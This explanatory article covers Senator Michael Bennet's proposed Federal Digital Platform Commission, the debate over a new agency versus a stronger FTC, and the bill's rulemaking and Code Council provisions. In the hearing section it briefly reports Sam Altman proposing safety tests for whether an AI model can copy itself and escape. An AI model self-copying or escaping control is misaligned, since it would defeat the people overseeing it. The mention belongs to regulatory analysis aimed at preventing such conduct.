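# Senator Michael Bennet's proposals for a federal digital and AI regulator

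## Who is Michael Bennet, and what has he proposed on digital platforms and AI?

Michael Bennet is a Democratic United States senator from Colorado. Since 2022 he has argued that Congress should create a federal regulator for the companies that run social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and similar services, and since 2023 he has wanted the same regulator to oversee artificial intelligence. His main proposal is the Digital Platform Commission Act (the "commission bill"), which he first introduced on 12 May 2022. It would create a Federal Digital Platform Commission, a five-member agency that could write rules, investigate companies and impose civil penalties. Congress has not passed any version of it.

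Bennet's 2022 bill was mainly about "digital platforms", its term for online services that act as intermediaries between consumers, or between consumers and sellers. He reintroduced it in May 2023 with Peter Welch, a Democratic senator from Vermont, about six months after ChatGPT's public release. Nextgov, in *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023), reported that the new version would also cover online services whose content is "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". Axios (2023) quoted a passage from the new bill that lists generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, among the sources of harm.

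Bennet has also proposed narrower AI bills and written to the heads of AI and platform companies about child safety, the labelling of AI-made content and elections.

### Career and current position

Bennet was born in New Delhi in 1964 and trained as a lawyer at Yale. According to Voteview's entry *BENNET, Michael F. (1964-)*, he then spent two years as counsel to the US deputy attorney general, six as a managing director at the Anschutz Investment Company in Denver, and two as chief of staff to Denver's mayor, John Hickenlooper, who is now Colorado's other senator. Bennet ran the Denver public schools from 2005 to 2009, though he had no experience as a school administrator when he took the job. In January 2009 Colorado's governor appointed him to a vacant Senate seat. He won elections for the seat in 2010, 2016 and 2022, and ran briefly for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019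 and 2020.

None of those jobs was in the technology industry, but his years as a schools superintendent fit one recurring theme of his technology work, the effect of platforms and chatbots on children. He raised that concern with Axios around the time of the 2023 bill.

U.S. Senator Michael Bennet's official biography lists four committee seats, which determine the bills he can shape early on: Finance; Intelligence; Rules; and Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry. The Intelligence Committee matters most for AI. The Rules Committee handles federal election law, which gives him a say on deceptive AI content in campaigns, and Finance handles taxes and trade. He does not sit on the Commerce Committee, which received the commission bill in 2022 and so decided whether it advanced. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján of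 New Mexico had asked Senate leaders for a special committee to coordinate work on AI, because it "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". The Senate reassigns committee seats at the start of each Congress, so Bennet's list may change in January 2027.

In April 2025 Bennet announced that he would run for governor of Colorado. He lost the Democratic primary on 30 June 2026 to Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general. The Associated Press called the race when Weiser led by 10 percentage points (Paul, 2026, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*). Weiser won the general election in November (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). He had endorsed Bennet's commission bill when it was introduced in 2022, calling it "an important step" towards a federal regulatory framework in a list of endorsements published by Bennet's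 office.

Bennet kept his Senate seat after losing the primary. The Candidate, a website with profiles of politicians, lists his term as ending on 3 January 2029, which matches the six-year term he won in 2022. He will therefore serve through all of the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

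### How a bill moves through Congress, and how it lapses

Any senator can introduce a bill. The Senate refers it to the committee that covers its subject, and the committee's chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills never leave committee. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that Bennet's first commission bill never got past the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Bennet was not a member of that committee, so he could not vote on the bill there.

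A bill that leaves committee needs time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader controls. In practice, it also needs 60 of the 100 votes, because a smaller majority cannot end a filibuster (the tactic of blocking a vote by keeping debate open). The House of Representatives must then pass the same text. The president can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

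Senators sometimes try to pass a bill without most of these steps, which works only if no senator objects. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Bills also expire. A Congress lasts two years and ends on 3 January of an odd-numbered year. Whatever has not become law by then lapses, and a sponsor who wants to continue has to introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and goes back to committee. This explains why the commission bill has several versions:

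- The 2022 bill lapsed in January 2023.
- Bennet and Welch introduced the second version on 18 May 2023. Its number was S. 1671, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Sen. Michael Bennet (D-CO) Calls For Creation of Independent AI Agency* (2023). It lapsed in January 2025.
- On 23 September 2026 the two senators released a plan for a "Federal Digital Commission", which Keith (2026), in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’*, described as a revival of the earlier proposal.

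The 2026 plan came out just over three months before the end of the sitting Congress, leaving a committee almost no time to take it up. The sponsors will have to start again in 2027 if they want the new majority to consider it.

### Which federal agencies deal with technology companies now?

Bennet wants his commission to be an independent agency, which sits outside the cabinet departments and is run by commissioners with fixed terms. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, but Congress has often barred the president from dismissing commissioners without good cause. How far courts will uphold that kind of protection matters a good deal for Bennet's plan. In a letter to the Senate's Democratic leader, Bennet (2023) compared his commission with two existing independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which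 regulates the stock market.

Agencies of this type do much of their work through rulemaking, which turns a general statute into detailed binding rules. If Congress tells an agency to make a product safe for children, for example, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from companies and the public, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. The final rule binds every company it covers, although companies can challenge it in court. In enforcement, the agency accuses a particular company of breaking an existing law or rule, and the resulting order or settlement binds that company. Much of the case for the commission bill depends on this difference, since Bennet wants rules in place before the harm occurs.

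Three federal bodies currently do most of the work on technology companies, and Congress has not put any of them in charge of AI.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** is an independent agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. It can act against a company that deceives its customers or treats them unfairly, whatever the product, so AI companies are already covered. The law firm K&L Gates advised clients in *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) that the FTC applies consumer protection law to claims about an AI product's accuracy, safety and effect on business growth, so companies need evidence for such claims now. The FTC also enforces the federal law on the online privacy of children under 13.

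**The Justice Department**, a cabinet department, shares competition law with the FTC and enforces it by suing companies in federal court, where a judge decides on the remedy. That can take years and may not produce what the department asked for. In September 2026 a federal judge rejected the department's request to break up Google's advertising technology business. The department also takes positions in other parties' lawsuits, and in the same month it backed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*. It can also act on AI systems under civil rights law, where K&L Gates noted that enforcement depends on a system's outcomes.

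The FCC, which Congress created in 1934, is the independent agency that regulates telephone, radio, television, cable and satellite communications. It has no general authority over search engines, social networks or chatbots, and it deals with AI mostly where AI affects the communications it already regulates. In February 2024, for example, it ruled that the federal law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. The trade press calls Bennet's proposed commission a "digital FCC", and it would resemble the FCC in being a specialist commission for a single sector.

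In the 2022 press release *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms*, Bennet's office wrote that the Justice Department and the FTC lacked the expert staff for sustained oversight of platforms and that existing statutes limited them to reacting case by case. Not everyone accepts this argument, and the obvious alternative is a stronger FTC.

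### What a senator's letter can and cannot do

Much of Bennet's work on AI has taken the form of letters, which have no legal force. A company can answer in full, answer vaguely or ignore them. Congress can compel documents and testimony through committee subpoenas, but an individual senator cannot issue one.

Senators write to companies anyway because a letter puts questions on the public record, and a senator can later cite a vague answer as an argument for legislation. A letter takes little effort and needs no votes, which matters to a senator whose bill is stuck in committee. It can also lead to a voluntary change, since companies often prefer a small concession to a public quarrel. However, a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes.

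Bennet has also lobbied his colleagues by letter. Three letters went to Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader was preparing AI legislation in 2023 and held the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with technology executives and critics. The Benton Institute's page *Senator Michael Bennet (D-CO)* dates the first letter to 30 August 2023. In it Bennet proposed requirements for AI developers, including risk assessments, outside audits and disclosure standards, according to his press release the following month (U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, 2023). He wrote again on 19 September, days after the first forum, to ask for a new agency.

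The third letter, from Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024), carried more political weight because of its other signatories, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. The two had a competing bill for a digital regulator. The four senators told Schumer that the moment required "a new federal agency to protect consumers, promote competition, and defend the public interest". The letter did not bind Schumer, and Congress created no such agency. Senate Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December 2026, so he remains the person to persuade.

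In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. In a public statement, Senator Michael Bennet (2025) objected that the order "weakens Colorado's ability to protect children and consumers". He said that Congress should pass a bipartisan law and that states must be free to act until it does.

### Main proposals, letters and statements, 2022–2026

| Date | What Bennet did |
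|---|---|
| 12 May 2022 | Introduced the first commission bill |
| March 2023 | Wrote to AI and platform companies about chatbots and children |
| April 2023 | Introduced the ASSESS AI Act, a bill for a task force on the federal government's use of AI |
| 18 May 2023 | Reintroduced the commission bill with Welch, now with AI in the text |
| 21 June 2023 | Made the case for the commission in a Senate floor speech |
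| June 2023 | Wrote to AI and platform companies about labelling AI-generated content |
| 30 August 2023 | Wrote to Schumer about labels, disclosure, risk assessments and audits |
| 19 September 2023 | Wrote to Schumer to ask for a new federal agency |
| 23 January 2024 | Repeated that request in a joint letter with Graham, Warren and Welch |
| Spring 2024 | Wrote to platform companies about elections |
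| 16 December 2025 | Issued a statement against Trump's order on state AI laws |
| 23 September 2026 | Released, with Welch, the plan for a Federal Digital Commission |

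## Why does Bennet want a new agency instead of a stronger FTC?

Bennet has praised the staff of the FTC and the Justice Department as hard-working public servants, but he argues that neither agency can write and enforce rules for digital platforms, and that Congress cannot either. He has made much the same argument since 2022, most fully in a Senate floor speech on 21 June 2023.

### Bennet's argument

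The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few digital platforms hold great power over the economy, children and democratic debate, and almost no law governs how they use it.
2. Congress cannot write the detailed rules itself, because technology changes faster than legislation and members of Congress lack the expertise.
3. The FTC and the Justice Department cannot fill the gap. They lack specialist staff, they cover the whole economy, and they mostly act after the harm.
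4. Congress has faced this problem with earlier industries, and it responded by creating expert agencies.
5. Congress should therefore create one for digital platforms and AI.

To show the platforms' power, Bennet (2023) told the Senate in *Digital Platforms* that Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were together worth $9 trillion, about as much as the American banking, oil and gas, and pharmaceutical sectors combined. He also argued that users had never really agreed to hand over their data, comparing the platforms' terms to contracts of adhesion, which one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. For Bennet, the most important effect of a commission would be to put the American people "in a negotiation" with the platforms, because a regulator can bargain with a company like Meta on behalf of users who cannot do so individually.

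Bennet's evidence of harm was weaker. Much of the speech concerned anxiety and depression among teenagers. He had "no doubt" that these problems were correlated with social media, but acknowledged that he had no data that evening on whether it caused them. He wanted companies to share their data with independent researchers, as tobacco companies eventually had to.

Bennet argued that senators do not debate new drug approvals or write safety guidelines for airlines, so nobody should expect them to regulate a technology "moving at quantum speed like AI". The bill's one-page summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (Bennet and Welch, 2023), added that Congress had offered only narrow solutions after problems had already arisen. This is a good reason to give the work to an agency, but it applies equally to the FTC and a new agency.

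The case for a new agency therefore rests mainly on complaints about the FTC and the Justice Department. Bennet's 2022 press release has the longest list of these: a shortage of expert staff, statutes enforced case by case, the lack of a "tech-oriented culture" and a jurisdiction that spans the whole economy. In the release, Bennet also argued that competition and consumer protection law does not cover some harms, such as disinformation, addiction and the decline of local journalism.

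Congress could address some of these complaints by strengthening the FTC. It could pay for more staff, give the agency explicit power to write rules for platforms, and add addiction to its duties. Only the complaints about focus and culture point specifically to a separate agency. The FTC also polices funeral homes, car dealers and debt collectors, and it may never give platforms sustained attention, whatever its budget.

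Bennet has presented the commission as one of several reforms. In *Social Media and Democracy*, a speech in Boulder in February 2023, he also called for limits on targeted advertising to children, antitrust remedies, more transparency, and changes to Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post (Bennet, 2023).

### Do the precedents support him?

In the floor speech, Bennet's historical examples were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he dated to 1906, the FCC, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis. The one-page summary replaced the CFPB with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and described all three as "dedicated independent agencies".

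Among Bennet's examples, only the FCC is an independent commission. The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the FAA to the Department of Transportation. A single administrator runs the FAA, although Bennet told the Senate that "a commission" handles airline safety. The CFPB also has one director. The examples support Bennet's claim that Congress turns to specialists when an industry becomes too complex for it, but they do not show that the specialists need their own independent commission. They are also consistent with a specialist bureau inside the FTC.

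If its statute were weak, a new commission could also react too late, as Bennet says the FTC does. The FDA was an expert body, but it had this problem for three decades because the 1906 law did not let the government review drugs before companies sold them. Congress required proof of safety before sale only in 1938, a year after an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people.

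Aviation is a mixed example. Flying on American airlines became very safe under the FAA, but the FAA let Boeing do much of the safety certification for its own 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Bennet did not mention that Congress created another aviation regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. It kept new competitors out of the major routes for decades, and Congress abolished it.

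The FCC is the model Bennet cites most often. He told the Senate that he was proposing "an FCC for digital platforms" and that "it is not really more complicated than that". He again called for an agency like the FCC, this time one "dedicated to social media and artificial intelligence", in his office's *As Tech CEOs Come to Washington, Bennet Pushes For New Federal Body* (September 2023). Like the FCC, the new agency would have five commissioners confirmed by the Senate. The comparison fits its powers less well, because much of the FCC's authority over broadcasters comes from the licences they need to use the airwaves, and a social network needs no licence. Applying the FCC model to online speech also raises constitutional questions.

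### Where the idea came from

When Bennet introduced his first bill, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote that the bill drew on concepts from *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, a 2019 book by Harold Feld, the group's senior vice president. The group also credited the advocacy of its president Chris Lewis, former president Gene Kimmelman, and two policy staff members. Welch, then in the House, introduced a nearly identical bill there later in 2022.

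Feld made the basic case for a regulator devoted to one sector, which he called a "cop on the beat". In The Washington Post's *Senator to introduce bill giving Big Tech its own federal watchdog*, he added that a commission's oversight would be more independent because its members would come from both parties, as at the FTC and the FCC. In a paper on the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T, Feld's colleagues at Public Knowledge argued that the country had needed both a specialist regulator and antitrust enforcers.

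Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, was more interested in how such an agency should work. In 2020 he, Kimmelman and Phil Verveer, a communications lawyer, published a proposal at Harvard for a digital platform agency. Wheeler endorsed Bennet's bill for what he called its "new agile regulatory model", and argued that industrial-era procedures had proved insufficient for the internet. The bill's clearest example of that approach is the Code Council, which would bring together technical experts, companies and public interest groups to draft standards.

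The academics who endorsed the bill in 2022 each stressed a different benefit:

- Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who had been the chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, emphasised competition. She pointed to the commission's power to require data portability, which lets users take their data to a rival service, and interoperability, which lets services work with each other. She expected these tools to create competition immediately, alongside antitrust enforcement.
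- Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University valued a single agency with the resources to write rules for the sector together with industry and civil society. He expected it to supplement the existing agencies.
- Verveer, by then at the Harvard Kennedy School, praised the bill's respect for free expression.
- Scott Babwah Brennen of the University of North Carolina was interested in research. He thought a commission could carry out and fund studies of platform power, product design and the effects of regulation itself.

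Scott Morton's endorsement carries particular weight because she had worked at one of the existing enforcers. The list of endorsers includes regulators, scholars and advocates, several of whom had been making the same argument for years, but no platform companies.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Two days before Bennet and Welch reintroduced the commission bill, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held a hearing on AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry.

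PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman called for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release (for example, whether it can copy itself and escape), and audits by independent experts. Only models above a threshold would need a licence. Altman said that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power behind a model, but he preferred to measure capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents.

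Marcus went further. He wanted a cabinet-level organisation, an FDA-style safety review before widespread release, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. He also favoured an international body.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them. When Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency for AI, she replied, "I don't think so." She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risks, as the EU was planning to do, and to build on existing regulators. Her position softened later in the hearing. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency alongside existing regulators, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

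Several senators already supported a federal AI agency, including, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Graham, Booker, Welch and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Welch used his turn to promote the commission bill, telling the witnesses that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology.

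The hearing changed Bennet's argument for the bill more than its text, which he and Welch introduced two days later and must have mostly drafted beforehand. His June speech largely repeated the one he had given in Boulder in February, including the passages on the precedents and the FTC, but it added the comparison with drug approvals and airlines and the remark that the FTC had lacked the necessary expertise even "before generative AI". He also cited Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, who he said had testified that "we urgently need a new regulator". In February his case had rested on advocates, scholars and former officials. By June a Republican senator had also publicly asked for an agency.

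Altman had not endorsed Bennet's plan. He wanted licences for future systems, and told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time. The one-page summary of the commission bill lists fines, investigations, audits and rules, but no licences. Altman also told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that it was tempting to think of ChatGPT in terms of social media, but that "this is not social media" and needed a different response. Bennet wants one agency to regulate both social media and AI. Altman's testimony therefore supports Bennet's argument that existing law may not be enough for advanced AI, but not the idea that a platform regulator should handle it.

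### Could Congress simply strengthen the FTC?

The most direct objection is that the FTC already has the authority it needs. Montgomery argued at the hearing that existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields, and that debate about a new agency should not delay action on present harms. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, similarly insisted that the law contained no exemption for AI. Fortune (2023) reported that federal agencies had already promised to crack down on AI products that broke civil rights and consumer protection laws.

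Other critics of the status quo agreed that the FTC needed more power but wanted to keep digital regulation there. *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022) describes a House bill from early 2022 that would have created a Bureau of Digital Services Oversight and Safety inside the FTC. This bill comes closest to the "stronger FTC" that Bennet rejects.

Defenders of a new agency reply that the existing ones are too weak. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told Montgomery that they were under-resourced and lacked many of the statutory powers they needed. The FTC's record gives this claim mixed support. The agency wrote detailed rules when the 1998 children's online privacy law required it to, but it has struggled when relying on its general powers. It began work on rules for commercial surveillance in August 2022, but Khan left office without issuing a final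 version. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its rule on cancelling subscriptions because the FTC had skipped a required step.

Lawsuits are even slower. Both agencies were suing Silicon Valley companies over alleged antitrust violations when Bennet introduced his first bill, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrat proposes forming Big Tech watchdog*. The FTC had sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and it lost the case nearly five years later, in November 2025.

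This record supports Bennet's complaint that the FTC reacts case by case. But it also weakens his argument for a new agency, because the children's privacy rules show that the FTC can set rules in advance when Congress clearly tells it to.

The complaint about staff has a similar weakness. The FTC opened an Office of Technology in February 2023, four months before the floor speech, which suggests that an existing agency can hire specialists, and more money would help it hire more. Hendrix reported that the 2022 bill's planned budget for the new commission was $100 million in the first year, rising to $500 million a year by the fifth. The FTC's entire budget for 2022 was about $377 million, so giving it that $500 million instead would more than double its funding. Bennet's best remaining argument, which is harder to test, is about focus: an enlarged FTC might still move its staff to other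 industries whenever a new chair had different priorities.

### Would a new agency duplicate others and start too late?

Montgomery pointed out that several regulators already handle problems such as election misinformation. A new commission would add another, and companies could face different demands from each. Booker replied that it is normal for an important technology to have several regulators. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates car emissions, while other agencies handle vehicle safety and trucks. According to Bennet and Welch's summary, the commission would also have to support and coordinate with the antitrust and consumer protection agencies.

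The AT&T case is the best evidence that overlap between a sector regulator and antitrust enforcers need not be wasteful. The Justice Department broke up the telephone monopoly through a lawsuit in 1984, after FCC rules had opened the telephone equipment market to competitors. Public Knowledge uses the case to show that the two kinds of agency can reinforce each other. It is one case, though, from an industry the FCC had already regulated for decades.

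Bennet's commission would realistically need a few years to issue its first major rules. Congress created the CFPB in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with staff and powers taken from existing regulators, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Bennet's commission would need five confirmations and would inherit less, because no existing agency has a large staff of platform specialists to hand over. The delay is a serious drawback for AI regulation, since the systems the commission studied in its first year might be obsolete by the time its rules took effect.

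At the hearing, Booker proposed using the existing regulators now while Congress designed the right agency for later. Montgomery accepted this but emphasized giving regulators the skills and resources they need.

### Who would influence the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Marcus supported a new agency but raised this danger at the hearing, warning of something like "greenwashing", in which the government appears to act and "nothing really happens".

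A specialist agency is more vulnerable to capture by industry than a general one. Its staff deal with the same companies every day and may hope to work for them later, while the FTC oversees so many industries that no single one dominates its work. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was more worried about expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around" any that lacked money and scientists. The FDA, one of Bennet's precedents, had failures as well as successes, he added.

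Feld argues that a commission's bipartisan membership would help protect it from industry capture. That protection looks weaker than it did in 2022, because President Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The bill also limits the industry's formal role by giving platform representatives only six of the 18 seats on the Code Council. History doesn't settle the dispute, because the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines it regulated, while the FCC helped to open AT&T's equipment market. The outcome depended heavily on each agency's powers and how it used them.

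Regulation might also protect the largest companies from competition, even if the regulator stayed honest. Marcus warned that heavy requirements could "keep out the little players", and Blumenthal agreed that rules can help big companies grow bigger. Altman welcomed regulation, and Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with lighter treatment for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects.

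Bennet's supporters say the commission would adjust its rules to a platform's size and dominance, and that the strictest duties would apply only to systemically important platforms. Scott Morton goes further, arguing that data portability and interoperability would make it easier for a small rival to win customers from a dominant platform.

Bennet's plan is less likely than Altman's to shut out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept competitors out because airlines needed its permission to fly a route, and the AI licensing agency Altman proposed would have the same kind of power over new developers. Under the commission bill, as Bennet and Welch summarised it, a start-up could launch a service without asking permission. It would still have to pay for lawyers and compliance staff, and the cost would depend on the commission's rules.

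## How would the Federal Digital Platform Commission work?

The commission bill would impose few duties on platforms directly and would leave most of their obligations to rules that the commission wrote later, so the text mainly sets out the agency's own powers, duties and deadlines. The 2023 version, by Bennet and Welch, has 20 sections and takes much of its structure from the Communications Act of 1934, the law that created the FCC. It would require the commission to regulate according to "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard from broadcasting law. One clause mentions a "licensee", although the commission would issue no licences.

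The bill gives the commission seven purposes. The commission should promote access to platforms for civic life, education and the economy; access to government services and public safety; competition; and a marketplace of ideas with diverse views. It should also prevent harmful concentrations of private power over digital infrastructure, protect consumers from abusive practices, and make sure platforms' algorithmic processes are fair, transparent and safe. These purposes can conflict. For example, making a messaging service open itself to rivals could increase competition but make users' messages less secure. The bill does not rank the purposes, so the commissioners would have to decide which should take priority.

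### Five commissioners and their staff

The president would appoint the five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose the chair. Each would serve for five years and could stay on until a successor took office. Commissioners could not have another job, and neither they nor their close relatives could have a financial interest in a company that the commission significantly regulates, or in its direct competitors.

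At most three of the five commissioners could belong to the same party, but this would not guarantee a bipartisan commission. Three members would make a quorum, and vacancies would not reduce the commission's powers. A president could therefore fill three seats with members of one party, leave the other two empty, and still have a working agency. The FTC has a similar party limit, and it kept operating with only Republican commissioners after the dismissals of 2025. The commission bill also has no clause restricting the president's power to dismiss commissioners, which could affect the agency's independence.

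Bennet complained partly that the FTC lacked expertise. His commission would have to give priority, where practicable, to hiring people with a background in computer science, data science, application development or technology policy. Commissioners would earn salaries on the Securities and Exchange Commission's scale, which is more generous than the ordinary federal one, but the bill offers these hires no special pay, and most engineers would join under the normal civil service rules. The commission would struggle to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies it regulates.

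The bill would also let the commission recruit and train software engineers, computer scientists and data scientists as unpaid volunteers to look for violations, adapting a provision that lets the FCC use amateur radio operators to monitor the airwaves. The volunteers would not count as federal employees. The commission could set rules of conduct for them but would not have to, and without such rules an engineer might monitor a competitor of their own employer.

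### The general power to write rules

The commission could write rules to carry out the act, and would have to tailor them, as appropriate, to the size, dominance and other attributes of particular platforms. It would use the standard federal procedure of public notice and comment, which is simpler than the one the FTC must follow when it uses its general powers to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has had to offer informal hearings on such rules since 1975 and, since 1980, to publish a preliminary economic analysis of any that would have a large economic effect. A court struck down the FTC's subscription rule in 2025 because the agency had skipped that analysis.

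In a non-binding passage, Bennet and Welch recommend that the commission draw, where practical, on two common law principles: the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and the duty to deal, which requires some businesses to serve customers or competitors who ask. They also want the commission to anticipate and limit risks to the economy, society and politics, and to balance them against other interests.

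Existing agencies would keep their powers. The commission would have to sign cooperation agreements with the FCC, the FTC and the Justice Department. The commission and any federal agency that investigated or regulated platforms' effects on competition, consumers or democratic values would have to consult each other. Neither could veto the other's decisions, so a platform could still face conflicting demands.

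### Rules for the largest platforms

The commission would have 180 days, counted from the Senate's confirmation of its third member, to decide whether to write rules for systemically important platforms on six subjects:

- data portability and interoperability;
- recommendation systems and other algorithmic processes, covering fairness, transparency, harmful bias, auditing, accountability and explainability (whether anyone can account for a system's results);
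- transparency about terms of service, including content moderation;
- regular public assessments of how harmful content spreads on the platform and what the company is doing about it;
- disclosures that would let the commission oversee the platform, outside auditors check its risk assessments, and trusted researchers study it;
- accessibility for people with disabilities.

The deadline applies only to the decision, so the commission could meet it by voting to write none of these rules. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) overstates the text by saying that the new version would require certain platforms to conduct audits and public risk assessments. Platforms would have those duties only if the commission chose to create them.

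The bill also doesn't define "fair", "bias" or "harmful content". The commissioners would have to decide what these terms mean, and a new majority could change the definitions.

### Which platforms would be systemically important?

A platform would qualify if it met all four of these criteria:

1. It is open to the public on one side, as a social network is open to users while it sells advertising to businesses.
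2. It has significant engagement among its users, which may include private groups, public groups and shared posts.
3. It does business mainly across state or national borders.
4. Its operations have significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts.

The commission would define the last criterion through rulemaking. The bill suggests five factors that the definition could include:

- the platform's ability to shape the national dissemination of news;
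- its ability to cause someone significant, immediate and demonstrable harm by excluding them;
- its market power;
- its number of unique daily users;
- how far businesses, especially small ones, depend on it to reach customers.

The commission would have to designate any platform that met the criteria. Facebook would almost certainly qualify, because its users join groups and share posts with each other. A search engine may influence the news more than most social networks do, but its users mostly do not engage with one another, so the commission might have to interpret the second criterion loosely to cover it.

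The timetable is also awkward because the commission could not apply the fourth criterion until it had finished the rulemaking that defines it, and that could easily take more than 180 days. It might therefore have to decide on special rules for the largest platforms before it could identify those platforms.

The commission could write special rules for a designated platform and require annual reports from it. It could decide what the reports contained and demand answers to specific questions. A company that missed the deadline would forfeit $10,000 a day for the first 30 days. After that, the commission could set a higher daily amount, up to 1 percent of the company's global revenue in the previous year. Read literally, that limit applies to each day of delay, although a court might be reluctant to accept that reading.

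### Rules to protect children

The age-appropriate design code is one of the few rules the commission would have to write. It would set requirements for design and data privacy and prohibit certain design features and data practices. Axios compared it to the codes in the United Kingdom and California. The British code covers services that children are likely to use and requires, for example, high privacy settings by default.

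Bennet and Welch left most of the code's content to the commission. Their bill does not specify the age at which protection ends or name any banned feature. The commission would also choose which companies the code covers, so it could include services too small to be systemically important.

The commission would have to issue the code within 180 days of the third commissioner's confirmation. It would first have to publish a draft and accept comments for at least 45 days, which leaves at most 135 days for everything else, including hiring people to write the draft. New agencies take longer than that to get going, as the CFPB did. The commission would probably miss the deadline or adopt a code that copied an existing one.

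Within the same 180 days, the commission would only have to "begin the process" of developing standards for verifying users' ages. The bill sets no deadline for finishing them and does not specify which services would have to use them.

### How would the Code Council work?

The Code Council would draft codes of behaviour, technical standards and other policies for platforms, including standards for the transparency and accountability of algorithmic processes. The commission's chair would appoint the council's 18 members for three-year terms, with the commission's approval, and a third of them would be replaced each year.

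Six members would represent platforms or their trade associations, and at least three would have to come from systemically important platforms or associations that include them. Another six would come from public interest groups, universities and similar bodies. The last six would be technical experts in fields such as engineering, data science and machine learning. Apart from the platform representatives, members generally could not have a financial interest in online services, though the commission could waive this rule for minimal interests. The chair and vice chair would always be one platform representative and one public interest member, swapping roles each year.

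The bill sets no voting threshold for the Council. If it decided by simple majority, the platform representatives would need three allies to force a tie and block a proposal. They could not control the Council alone, but they would help write the first draft of many rules.

A code would go through these steps:

1. The commission opens the process, on its own initiative, after a petition from the public or a platform, or after a vote of the Council.
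2. The Council drafts a proposal, accepts comments from anyone interested and publishes the factual record.
3. Between 180 and 360 days after the process opened, the Council votes on whether to recommend the proposal. Members who disagree may submit minority views.
4. The commission publishes the recommendation for comment, for at least 45 and at most 90 days.
5. The commission adopts, rejects or modifies the proposal and explains its decision publicly.
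6. The commission issues rules to carry out the decision, using the standard federal procedure.

The commission would then have to review the code, and update it if necessary, at least once every five years.

The shortest possible time from opening a code to a decision is 225 days (180 plus 45), or about seven and a half months, if the commission decides on the day comments close. If each stage takes as long as the bill allows, comments close after 450 days (360 plus 90), or about 15 months.

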